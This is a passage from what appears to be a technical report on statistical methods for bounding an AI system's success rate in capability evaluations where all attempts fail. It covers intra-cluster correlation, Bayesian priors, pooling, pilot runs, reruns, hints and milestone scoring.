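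An evaluator can check for this problem by finding out how each set of tasks was chosen and applying the same rule to both. For example, if the harder set contains only tasks that an earlier model could not solve, the evaluator can remove from the easier set every task that model solved, then recalculate the ICC. If the ICC changes a lot, the original value partly reflected tasks that the harder set excludes by design.

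### Prompts and tools

Tools can let models solve tasks they otherwise fail. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, gave models 15 tasks involving transport and city data. One task was to convert a file of points of interest into a clean table. When eight models had to answer in a single response, all 40 attempts at this task failed. When the same models could inspect files, run code and correct their work, 35 of 40 attempts succeeded.

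A change to the prompt can help with some tasks and hurt with others. García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried adding a summary of the input files. This raised successes from 12 to 34 out of 40 on a task that matched places to their nearest transport stop, but lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on a task that required a validation script. Such a change alters how p varies across tasks, even if the overall success rate stays the same.

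Some prompt changes make little difference. Nguyen tested four technical changes to how the coding agent's prompts reached the model, using 231 tasks and 4,620 runs. Three of the changes affected 85% to 90% of the agent's requests, but none had a detectable effect on the success rate. In each comparison, at least 172 of the 231 tasks had the same number of successes as in the standard setup.

An evaluator cannot tell in advance which kind of change they are dealing with. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on four scientific tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, and found that the information in the prompt affected scores more than the time limit or model size did. The best check is to run the exact set-up from the evaluation where almost every attempt failed on the easier tasks and calculate the ICC from those runs, instead of borrowing one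 that someone else measured with different prompts or tools.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. At a temperature of 0, the model always outputs the most likely next piece of text, so repeated attempts can be almost identical. García-Carrasco and colleagues saw this in preliminary runs and switched to the settings recommended for each model.

If all attempts at a task are identical, the ICC is 1 and the upper bound for 26 failed tasks is 10.9%. An evaluator who borrowed an ICC of 0.304 from runs at a higher temperature would report a bound of 4.2%.

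Lowering the temperature reduces the variation between answers to the same question but also changes the average score (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). An evaluator therefore cannot simply adjust an ICC for a different temperature.

The evaluator should first check that both evaluations used the same sampling settings. They can also compare the transcripts of several failed attempts at one task, even if no attempt in the evaluation succeeded. If the transcripts are nearly identical, the evaluator should count one attempt per task. Different transcripts do not prove that the ICC is low, because a system that lacks a necessary skill can fail in many different ways.

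### Time and token limits

A time or token limit makes some unfinished attempts count as failures. In the GAIA and FRAMES experiments, any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. The published ICCs therefore apply to those models under that limit.

A limit can raise or lower the ICC. If only long tasks exceed it, the system remains just as reliable on shorter ones and the ICC stays high. If slow servers cause attempts to time out at random, p falls by the same factor on every task and the ICC falls too.

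Other settings can affect how often a limit matters. When one of the prompt changes in Nguyen's experiment removed the model's earlier reasoning from later requests, the share of runs that ended unsolved at the five-minute limit rose from 1.8% to 11.5%. Wiedmann and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes and found that extra time improved results only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model.

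For each task, the evaluator should count how many failed attempts ended at a limit. If many did, they should measure the ICC on easier tasks under a limit that stops a similar share of attempts. If nearly all attempts at some tasks ran out of time, the evaluator also learns little about what the system could do with more time.

### A few tasks solved reliably

Borrowing an ICC from an earlier model is most dangerous when the new model starts to solve a small number of tasks almost every time. If the earlier model succeeded only occasionally, its ICC would be far too low for the new model.

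Agents often behave in this all-or-nothing way, either solving a task in every run or failing it in every run. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that an agent succeeded in some but not all of its runs on 1 of 18 test tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 (a benchmark of command-line tasks), 16 of 75 in τ³-bench and 22 of 120 in AutoBench.

To check for this pattern, the evaluator should get the number of successes on each task and recalculate the ICC with one task left out at a time. For Qwen3.5-9B on the bank's tasks, leaving out one task would lower the ICC from 0.68 to about 0. Such a large change means the estimate is imprecise, but it does not justify discarding the task as an outlier, because a system that reliably solves one task in a hundred can produce an all-zero record on 20 tasks.

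An evaluator with results from two successive models can calculate the newer model's sibling pass rate on the tasks that the older model never solved and the newer one sometimes does. This rate is close to the ICC when successes are rare. If it is 80%, the newer model tends to solve these tasks reliably rather than by luck, and an ICC of 0.3 borrowed from the older model would be too low for the next system.

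## Combining several borrowed values in a prior distribution

Published ICCs for AI systems range from below 0.1 to above 0.9, and an evaluator who borrows only one has to treat it as exactly right. Medical ICCs also vary widely. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) estimated 1,039 ICCs from 31 studies, with a median of 0.010 and a maximum of 0.840. For one questionnaire on physical functioning, the ICC ranged from 0.001 to 0.055 across six data sets.

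The evaluator can spread probability over all the plausible values instead of picking one. Bayesian statisticians call this distribution a prior. After the evaluation, the evaluator multiplies each value's prior probability by the chance of the observed record under that value, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which combines the earlier evidence with the new record.

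### Building a prior from earlier estimates

Turner, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Prior distributions for the intracluster correlation coefficient, based on multiple previous estimates*, showed how to build a prior for a planned medical trial from the ICCs of completed ones. Their model has three levels:

estimated ICC ~ Normal(true ICC, sampling variance)

logit(true ICC) ~ Normal(study mean, σ_w² / outcome weight)

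study mean ~ Normal(overall mean, σ_b² / study weight).

The first level of the model accounts for imprecision in the ICC estimates. The second uses the logit of each ICC, ln(ρ/(1−ρ)), to keep the ICC between 0 and 1. It also allows ICCs from the same study to be similar. The third describes how much studies differ. Less relevant studies or outcomes get a weight below 1. Halving the weight doubles the variance, which reduces the estimate's influence on the result.

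Turner and colleagues found that giving less relevant estimates less influence can make the anticipated ICC more precise, which can happen when the less relevant studies are also those whose estimates differ most. They used the prior to choose trial designs with enough statistical power across the likely range of ICCs, and showed how to include the same prior in a Bayesian analysis of the finished trial.

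In *Determining the Sample Size for a Cluster-Randomised Trial Using Knowledge Elicitation*, Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023) applied the model to a planned trial of incontinence care after stroke. They collected 34 ICCs from 16 trials and asked eight people, including a stroke survivor, to judge how relevant each was. The experts disagreed considerably, especially about the more relevant studies. The resulting distribution had a median of 0.030 and a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.33. With the median as the ICC, the trial needed 450 to 480 patients, compared with 500 to 600 under the usual approach.

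An evaluator with an all-zero record shouldn't use the median in this way. For 20 tasks with ten failures each, the plug-in bound is 1.9% at an ICC of 0.03 and 5.8% at 0.33. *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* used the entire ICC distribution, rather than a single value from it, to redesign an earlier trial from the same stroke research.

The same approach works for AI evaluations. Li and colleagues' benchmark of business tasks gave 12 ICCs for three models in the four harder business areas, ranging from 0.07 to 0.68. On the logit scale, their mean is −1.29 (an ICC of 0.22) and their standard deviation is 0.93. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.13 to 0.33, but the 95% prediction interval for the ICC of one new model and area is 0.03 to 0.70. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) treats estimation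 and prediction as separate aims, and an evaluator who borrows an ICC needs the prediction interval. This calculation ignores the sampling error in each ICC, which makes the prediction interval too wide. It also treats the 12 values as unrelated, although they come from only three models in one paper, which makes the interval too narrow.

To turn this prior into an upper bound, the evaluator can average the chance that every attempt fails over the prior and find the success rate at which that average is 5%. With the beta-binomial model, 20 tasks and ten attempts at each, the bound is 3.5%, compared with 2.9% when using only an ICC of 0.22. The 5% error rate holds only on average over the prior. If the true ICC is 0.6, a system with a success rate of 3.5% would fail all 200 attempts 18% of the time.

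Estimates from records with almost no successes should not be entered in the first level of the model. Tishkovskaya and colleagues calculate the sampling variance with a formula for continuous outcomes that depends on the ICC and the sample size, but not on the number of successes. For 20 tasks with ten attempts each and a true ICC of 0.6, the formula gives a standard error of 0.087. An estimate of 0 from a single success would then be almost seven standard errors too low, so it would count as strong evidence against an ICC of 0.6, even though such estimates are common when successes are rare. To include sparse records, an evaluator should enter the success counts instead of the ICC estimates and use a beta-binomial likelihood.

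Few medical trials have used such priors. *Bayesian statistics in the design and analysis of cluster randomised controlled trials* (Jones, Streeter and colleagues, 2021) found only seven main reports of trial results that used Bayesian methods at all, and none used them to plan the trial.

### What 200 failures do to the prior

Suppose an evaluator considers only two success rates, 5% and 0.5%, and two ICCs, 0.1 and 0.6, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The system then fails ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. The beta-binomial model gives these results.

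| Success rate | ICC | Prior | Chance of 200 failures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 25% | 0.0008 | 0.06% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 25% | 0.086 | 6.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 25% | 0.50 | 36.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 25% | 0.78 | 57.4% |

If the evaluator knew that the ICC was 0.1, the chance that the success rate is 5% would fall from 50% to 0.16%. If the evaluator knew it was 0.6, the chance would fall only to 9.8%. Because the evaluator doesn't know which ICC is correct, the chance is 6.3%. Replacing the two ICCs with their average, 0.35, would give 2.7%, less than half as much. Averaging understates the remaining risk because almost all of it comes from the possibility that the ICC is 0.6.

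The failures also raised the probability of the higher ICC from 50% to 64%. This apparent evidence about the ICC depends entirely on the assumed success rates. The probability would have risen to 99% if the evaluator had considered only the 5% rate, and to 61% with only the 0.5% rate. It would have stayed at 50% with a success rate of 0, because the failures would then be equally likely whatever the ICC.

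With a different prior, the same 200 failures can lower the probability of the higher ICC. Equal weights on the four combinations assume that the success rate and the ICC are independent, but Gulliford and colleagues found lower ICCs for rarer outcomes. Suppose the evaluator therefore gives 40% each to "5% with an ICC of 0.6" and "0.5% with an ICC of 0.1", and 10% to each of the other two combinations. Both ICCs still start at 50%, but the failures lower the probability of the higher ICC to 36%, because they make a low success rate more likely and this prior links low success rates to low ICCs. The probability of the 5% rate is now 11%, compared with 6.3% under equal weights.

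An evaluator therefore needs a joint prior for the success rate and the ICC, and has to justify how the prior links them. The evaluator should not report the posterior for the ICC as if the failures had measured it.

### Priors that look neutral

A flat prior does not avoid these choices, because a prior that is flat for one set of parameters is not flat for another. In a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the success rate is α/(α+β) and the ICC is 1/(α+β+1). In another common model, the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1−p)), are normally distributed across tasks with standard deviation σ. The table shows what three priors imply about the ICC when the success rate is 0.5%. The last column applies the plug-in formula to 20 tasks with ten failures each, using the median ICC.

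| Prior | Median ICC | Chance that the ICC exceeds 0.3 | Plug-in bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β each uniform between 0 and 10 | 0.12 | 5% | 3.1% |
| success rate and ICC each uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 70% | 7.9% |
| σ half-normal with scale 1, independent of the success rate | 0.003 | below 1% | 1.5% |

The first prior depends heavily on its arbitrary upper limit for α and β. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 lowers the median ICC from 0.12 to 0.014, because most of the possible pairs then have a large sum, which means a low ICC.

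The log-odds prior gives a low ICC because, as in the threshold model, a fixed spread means a lower ICC when successes are rare. With σ = 1, the ICC is 0.17 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.008 at 0.5%. At a success rate of 1%, an ICC above one half requires a σ of about 5. A half-normal prior with scale 1 puts a probability of less than one in a million on values that large, so it practically rules out a system that reliably solves a few tasks and fails the rest. An all-zero record can't correct such a prior, though data with plenty of successes could.

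### Pooling results across tasks and models

Some Bayesian methods give each task its own prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Dirichlet prior, which for pass/fail outcomes is a beta prior. If every task has a separate uniform prior, ten failures on a task lower its expected p from 50% to 1/12, or 8.3%. With ten failures on each of 20 tasks, and no successes, the 95% interval for the average p runs from about 5% to 12%, although a simple binomial calculation bounds this average at 1.5%. Because the priors are separate, failures on the first 19 tasks don't count as evidence that the twentieth is probably hard too.

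The choice of prior matters a lot. If each task instead has a beta prior with both parameters equal to 0.5, the expected p after ten failures is 4.5%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that a few runs per prompt were enough and did not make its estimates more sensitive to the prior. But its examples include a comparison in which one model won about half the time, and an all-zero record has no such variation in outcomes.

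Hierarchical models use results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes one such framework, published by AISI. It places related results in a common distribution on the log-odds scale and estimates the distribution's mean and spread together with the individual results. Through partial pooling, the model moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is little data. Applied to the 20 failed tasks, it would correct the 8.3% estimate, because each failed task would lower the shared mean.

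Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared the framework with three simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, as the amount of data varied, the framework's estimates of the effect of more reasoning changed only a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's. Stable estimates can still be wrong, and when there are no successes, a model's estimates may be stable only because the prior determines them.

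One of the HiBayES examples shows the danger of copying default settings. It compares a model's results on coding and reasoning, using a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 for the spread between the two domains. The estimated success rates were 47% and 84%, so each domain was about 0.9 from their midpoint in log-odds, nine times the scale of the prior. The 8,025 answers were enough to outweigh the prior. If an evaluator used the same prior for the spread between 20 tasks with no successes, the data could not correct it, and the bound would stay at about 1.5%.

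Pooling can make an estimate worse when the case being estimated differs from the rest of the group. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ICCs in four of Li and colleagues' business areas average 0.18 on the logit scale, but the ICC in bank IT support was 0.68. If every attempt at 20 bank tasks failed, the pooled value would give a plug-in bound of 3.8% instead of 10.1%. Pooling success rates across models carries the same risk. Claude Mythos Preview's predecessors had all failed to complete AISI's simulated network attack, so pooling it with them would have moved its estimated success rate towards zero.

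Pooling with easier tasks usually errs in the other direction, by making the estimated success rate for the failed tasks too high. But it can also make the ICC estimate too low, so an evaluator can't assume that pooling is cautious overall.

### The case for informative priors

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that evaluators who observe no events should use a prior that reflects what they really believe. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. Bayesian analyses with priors meant to be uninformative give corresponding limits from almost 0 to 1.8%, depending on the prior. With 20 patients, the highest of these limits is 13.3%.

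These priors also put half of their probability on reaction rates above 50%, which no doctor would believe. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

They also warn that choosing a cautious input can make the conclusion less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate would have put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, while the prior that Winkler and colleagues chose with the help of medical experts gave 5.3%. The bound gave a lower figure because it is a cautiously high false-positive rate,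 which makes the disorder seem less likely.

A high ICC can mislead an AI evaluator in the same way. It gives a cautious upper bound on the success rate, but for a fixed success rate it lowers the estimated chance that a user with ten attempts at one task will succeed at least once. If the evaluator assumes a success rate of 5%, that chance under the beta-binomial model is 30% at an ICC of 0.1 and only 12% at 0.6.

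Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that an explicit prior lets others examine and challenge the assumptions, and that researchers often know something about how a model will perform. They recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst looks at the results a prior implies before using it. This check would show the problem with separate uniform priors for the 20 tasks, which make the chance of 200 failures (1/11)²⁰, or practically zero.

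A predictive check can't determine the ICC, though. Both four-cell priors pass easily, with all-zero records having probabilities of 34% and 31%, but the probability of the higher ICC rises under one prior and falls under the other.

### Taking the worst prior

Engineers who assess nuclear safety systems and other critical software often use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "75% confident that the failure rate is below this value". Many priors are consistent with these beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. The rare event in this field is a software failure, which corresponds to an AI system's success in the examples here.

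Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply the method to tests that may be correlated. In their model, x is the chance that a test fails and λ is the chance that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without a failure is

(1−x) × [1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1−x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, that probability is 1−x however many tests the assessor runs. If the assessor gives positive correlation any probability at all, the worst-case confidence in the software rises, peaks and then falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. It falls because, after enough tests, a clean record is more likely under perfect correlation than under independent tests with even a very low failure rate.

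Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a bound on the failure rate. In one example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% upper bound of 0.000047 if the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1. Confidence doesn't fall this sharply if the assessor allows that the software might contain no faults. A few early failures can also help, because they rule out perfect correlation.

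The same thing can happen with AI tasks. Suppose an evaluator is 75% confident that a system's success rate is at most 0.5%, places no limit on the ICC, and wants to show that the success rate is at most 5%. The worst prior puts 75% of the probability on a success rate of exactly 0.5% with an ICC of 0, where an all-zero record is least likely. It puts the other 25% just above 5% with an ICC of 1, where an all-zero record is most likely. The table shows the resulting confidence that the success rate is at most 5%.

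| All-zero record | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 attempt each | 88% |
| 20 tasks, 10 attempts each | 75% |
| 20 tasks, 50 attempts each | 5% |
| 20 tasks, 10 attempts each, ICC at most 0.3 | 96% |
| 100 tasks, 2 attempts each | 99% |

Without a limit on the ICC, the 200 failures leave the evaluator about as confident as before, but 1,000 failures at the same tasks leave almost none of that confidence. The extra failures are evidence against a 0.5% success rate, which would probably have produced a success by then, but not against a system that always solves one task in twenty. If the evaluator were instead 75% confident that the system cannot solve any such task, the worst-case confidence would be 89% no matter how many attempts failed.

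AI evaluators can avoid this problem by drawing more tasks, as in the last row. The software model has a single chain of correlated tests and no equivalent of a separate task.

Winkler and colleagues would object that nobody holds the worst prior. An evaluator who held it would have to believe that a weak system succeeds purely by luck while a capable one is perfectly consistent. They recommend reporting the full posterior instead of an arbitrary worst case, so that others can use the part they need for their decisions.

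Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, agree that the worst prior doesn't describe the assessor's actual beliefs. Those beliefs are the stated constraints, and the worst prior is one that the constraints allow. Salako and Muhammad also note that the worst prior depends on the claim being assessed, as was noted in the study of self-driving cars.

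Salako and Muhammad show that as the evaluator adds constraints that describe a particular prior in finer detail, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. In the example, limiting the ICC to 0.3 is enough to raise the worst-case confidence from 75% to 96%.

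## Measuring the correlation with pilot runs and follow-up attempts

Borrowed values and priors give only indirect support for a cap on the ICC. An evaluator who can run more attempts may try to measure the ICC instead, either with a pilot beforehand or by following up on the evaluation's few successes.

### A pilot that worked

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 16 models each made five attempts at 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise website whose official judge decides whether a program passes. The ICCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 with a detailed prompt. With a minimal prompt, one model had an ICC of 0.47 and the others ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. On average, a model had the same outcome on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems.

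The researchers then tested how accurately they could have estimated the ICC from a small pilot. For each of 14 models, they randomly split the problems in half 200 times, estimated the ICC from two or three attempts at each problem in one half, and compared it with the ICC in the other half. The estimates were off by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. With all five attempts in both halves, the average error was still 0.08, so most of the error came from how the problems were split.

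An error of that size is tolerable. If an evaluator with 20 failed tasks allowed for it by raising the cap from 0.3 to 0.41, the sharp bound would rise from 4.7% to 6.2%.

But the models in this study passed between 31% and 87% of their attempts. Even the weakest would pass about 30 of the 100 attempts in a pilot with 50 problems and two attempts at each. All 2,800 pilots with two attempts per problem detected some variation between problems, but this is weak evidence that a pilot would do so when nearly every attempt fails.

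Medical researchers are less optimistic about pilots in general. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015) used simulations of continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and concluded that pilots are usually too small to estimate an ICC for planning the main trial. Pass/fail outcomes with few passes carry even less information.

### How often a pilot finds nothing

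Suppose the success rate is 1% and the ICC is 0.3, and that each task is either impossible or solvable with the same probability. The solvable tasks then have p = 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 31%, and make up 3.3% of the population. Ten attempts at a solvable task produce at least one success 97% of the time. A pilot with 20 tasks therefore contains no success with probability

(1 − 0.033 × 0.97)²⁰ ≈ 52%.

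The table repeats the calculation for other success rates, with the ICC still at 0.3.

| Success rate | No success | Successes on one task only | Successes on two or more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 81% |
| 1% | 52% | 34% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |

If p follows a beta distribution instead, a pilot at a 1% success rate has no successes 42% of the time. This is slightly better because more tasks have a small chance of success.

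A pilot with successes on only one task is not much more useful. The ANOVA estimate then depends only on how many of the ten attempts at that task succeeded. In this population, the estimate is usually between 0 and 0.44, and in 12% of these pilots it is exactly 0.

The LeetCode design would do no better here. With 50 tasks and two attempts at each, 43% of pilots would contain no success. A positive estimate would require both attempts at some task to succeed, which would happen in only 14% of pilots. With ten attempts per task, an evaluator would need 93 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

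### Rerunning the tasks that produced a success

Most attempts in such a pilot go to tasks the system cannot solve. Evaluators need fewer attempts if they run the system once on each of many tasks and rerun only the tasks it solved.

The reruns estimate the ICC because tasks are selected for rerunning in proportion to p, their probability of success on a single attempt. A task with p = 60% is twice as likely to be solved, and so rerun, as one with p = 30%. The expected pass rate on reruns is E[p²]/E[p], which equals the sibling pass rate, π + ρ(1−π). At a success rate of 1% and an ICC of 0.3, it is 30.7%.

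Geneticists use the same relationship for identical twins. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* gives the heritability of a disease as (λ−1)K/(1−K), where K is the share of the population with the disease and λ is the share of patients' identical twins with the disease, divided by K. Replacing K with π and λ with the rerun pass rate divided by π gives the formula for the ICC. The heritability formula assumes that the twins don't also share an environment that causes the disease. Reruns of an AI system would violate the corresponding assumption if they shared a temporary server fault.

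#### How many solved tasks the evaluator needs

Each solved task gives only one draw of p. Rerunning one task a hundred times measures that task's p precisely but leaves the average p of other solvable tasks almost unknown.

The evaluator can get a limit that holds for any distribution of p by using only the first rerun of each solved task. If every task had one attempt in the first round, these reruns are independent trials with a success probability of exactly π + ρ(1−π), so the usual binomial limits apply.

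| Solved tasks | First reruns that passed | 95% upper limit on the rerun pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 3 | 61% |

The last row is the typical result when the true rate is 31%. So ten solved tasks would justify a cap of only about 0.6, and at a success rate of 1% an evaluator would need to try about 1,000 tasks to find them. With that many tasks, the evaluator doesn't need the ICC to bound the success rate, since ten successes in 1,000 independent attempts give an upper bound of 1.7%. The measurement would be useful mainly for later evaluations with fewer tasks. Further reruns can tighten these limits, but only if the evaluator assumes something about how p varies among solvable tasks.

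#### Bias from many first-round attempts

Selection is no longer proportional to p when the first round has many attempts per task. With m attempts, a task produces at least one success with probability 1−(1−p)ᵐ, so selection favours reliable tasks much less than proportional selection would.

Suppose the system always solves one of 100 tasks, has a 5% chance on each of ten others and never solves the rest. The success rate is 1.5% and the ICC is 0.68. The table shows the average rerun pass rate if the evaluator gives every solved task equal weight.

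| First-round attempts per task | Average rerun pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 50 | 14% |

With one attempt per task, two thirds of the successes come from the task type that the system always solves. With 50 attempts, nearly all the tasks with a 5% chance have also produced a success, and these are ten times as common as the tasks it always solves. An evaluator who reran tasks after ten attempts each would estimate an ICC of 0.23. Using that estimate as the maximum ICC for an all-zero record from 20 tasks would give an upper bound of 3.8%, while the true ICC gives 9.9%.

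The evaluator can remove this bias by weighting each solved task by its number of first-round successes, so that a task solved on all ten attempts counts ten times as much as a task solved once. A task's expected number of successes is mp, so the weights are again proportional to p on average. The expected weighted total divided by the expected number of successes across all tasks is then 68%, the correct value. With few solved tasks, the ratio in any one sample can still be far off.

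Twin researchers face the same choice of weights. *Concordance Rates of Birth Defects After Assisted Reproductive Technology* distinguishes the pairwise rate, the share of affected pairs in which both twins have the condition, from the probandwise rate, the chance that a twin has it if the other does. If one pair has two affected twins and two pairs have one each, the pairwise rate is 1/3 and the probandwise rate is 2/4. *On the Origin of Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains that the pairwise rate depends on how thoroughly a study searches for patients, while the probandwise rate is robust to missed cases because a pair counts twice when the study finds both twins independently. In an AI evaluation, making more first-round attempts corresponds to searching more thoroughly for patients.

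#### Keeping the reruns separate

The estimate of the success rate must exclude reruns, because the evaluator reran only tasks that had already succeeded. Suppose one attempt at each of 200 tasks produces two successes, and ten reruns of each solved task produce six more in total. The first round gives a success rate of 1%, but pooling all attempts gives 8 out of 220, or 3.6%.

Averaging within each task first gives 0.36%, which does not solve the problem. Reruns can lower the score of a task that succeeded by luck, but they cannot raise the score of a solvable task that failed. The correct upper bound is 3.1% whatever happens in the reruns, because it uses only the two successes in 200 attempts.

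### Using hints to produce successes

If there is nothing to rerun, an evaluator can make the tasks easier, for example by adding hints, which sometimes let a model that failed every attempt succeed occasionally. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks in the video game Minecraft. The model failed every task at the fourth of five levels without help, but began to make progress there with hints.

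The effect of a hint depends on what the system lacks. *Memphis* (2026) simulates an agent that has to buy parts and have them made into lamps. A hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well raised the average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. *Sanzaru* (2026) gave teams of three agents hints on how to start coordinating, but none of its three levels of hint improved the success rate in a test with GPT-5.6-Luna.

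Even a hint that works can give a misleading ICC. In the population where 3.3% of tasks are solvable with p = 31% and the rest are impossible, the impossible tasks might all require one fact that the system doesn't know. A hint containing that fact could then give every task a p of 31%. The success rate would rise from 1% to 31%, and the evaluator would have plenty of data, but the ICC would fall from 0.3 to 0 because the tasks would no longer differ in p. Applying that ICC to the 20 tasks that the system failed without hints would give an upper bound of 1.5% instead of 4.7%.

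A hint can also increase the differences between tasks. If it reveals the answer to half of the tasks and is useless for the others, the ICC rises towards 1. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI research tasks, gave agents the reference solution as a hint. Scores improved on tasks that involved designing loss functions and rewards, where finding an approach is much of the work. Scores fell on tasks that involved building, filtering or augmenting datasets, where agents tried to copy the solution exactly and made coding mistakes.

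An easier variant of each task, such as one with a step already done, has the same weakness, but it keeps the same 20 tasks, so the evaluator can see which remain impossible. If the system still fails every attempt at 15 variants and passes nearly every attempt at the other five, a low cap on the correlation for the original tasks would be hard to defend. Mixed results on all 20 would be weaker evidence for a low cap, because the removed step may be the one that is impossible in only some of the original tasks.

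#### Converting help into a probability

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tried to infer a system's unaided success rate from how much help it needed. At each step, the system generated several continuations, ranked by the probability the model assigned to each, and a human expert chose the first one that looked useful. If the expert chose the i-th continuation, the method multiplied the estimated success probability by 1/[i(i+1)].

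This factor is at most one half, even if almost any continuation would have worked. A system that needed no help over ten steps would still get an estimate of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that its estimates were consistently too low and barely correlated with the true success rates. An ICC calculated from such estimates would reflect each task's number of steps as well as its difficulty.

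### Scoring milestones instead of full success

An evaluator can also give credit for parts of a task. Phuong and colleagues' milestone method, which produced the "Implement paper" record, starts the system from a prepared state at each milestone and multiplies the success rates. If a task has four milestones with a 30% chance of success at each, the chance of completing it is 0.8%, and 100 runs of the whole task would all fail 44% of the time. Twenty-five runs at each milestone would produce about seven or eight successes per milestone.

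The multiplication is valid only if every solution passes through the milestones in the given order. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. They had chosen highly sequential tasks, but the systems still found solutions that skipped or reordered the milestones.

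#### A shared cause

Milestones can also be misleading when a single cause affects all of them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, where a hidden factor set once per deployment determines whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Success has probability r. An evaluator who tests each milestone from a separate fresh start measures a pass rate of r for each and multiplies the two rates to get r². But in a real deployment, a system that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true probability of passing both is r. If r is 10%, the milestone estimate is 1%.

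The same dependence would change how to interpret the all-zero record from "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues used ten failures at each of four milestones to calculate an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a complete run succeeds, based on a 97.5% Bayesian interval. If one hidden factor governed all four milestones, the 40 failures would only show, at the same level of confidence, that r, and therefore the chance of completing the whole task, is below 8.8%. The evaluator cannot determine from separate tests of the milestones which limit is closer to the truth.

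#### Why the ICC changes

A milestone ICC is not the same as the ICC for full success, even if attempts at different milestones are independent. Suppose each task has two milestones, and the system passes each milestone with 90% probability on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. Both milestones then have an ICC of 0.64.

| How the difficulties match | Chance of full success | ICC for full success |
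|---|---|---|
| the same tasks are easy at both milestones | 81% on half of the tasks, 1% on the rest | 0.66 |
| each task is easy at one milestone and hard at the other | 9% on every task | 0 |

The evaluator therefore has to know how each task's difficulty at one milestone relates to its difficulty at the next. If nearly every attempt fails at the last milestone, the data on that milestone are as sparse as the data on full success, and successes at earlier milestones cannot make up for the missing data.

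Milestones within complete runs can still help explain the failures, though they don't give a number for the ICC. If all ten attempts at a task stop at the same point, the system may lack something the task requires, which would be a reason to keep the cap on the ICC high. If the attempts stop at many different points, chance may play a larger part.

### New tasks or more attempts

After ten failures on a task, an eleventh attempt is rarely worth making. In the population where solvable tasks have p = 31%, only about one in 1,200 tasks with ten failures is solvable. An eleventh attempt at a task from this group has a 0.03% chance of success, compared with 1% for the first attempt at a new task. Under a beta distribution with the same success rate and ICC, the eleventh attempt has a 0.19% chance.

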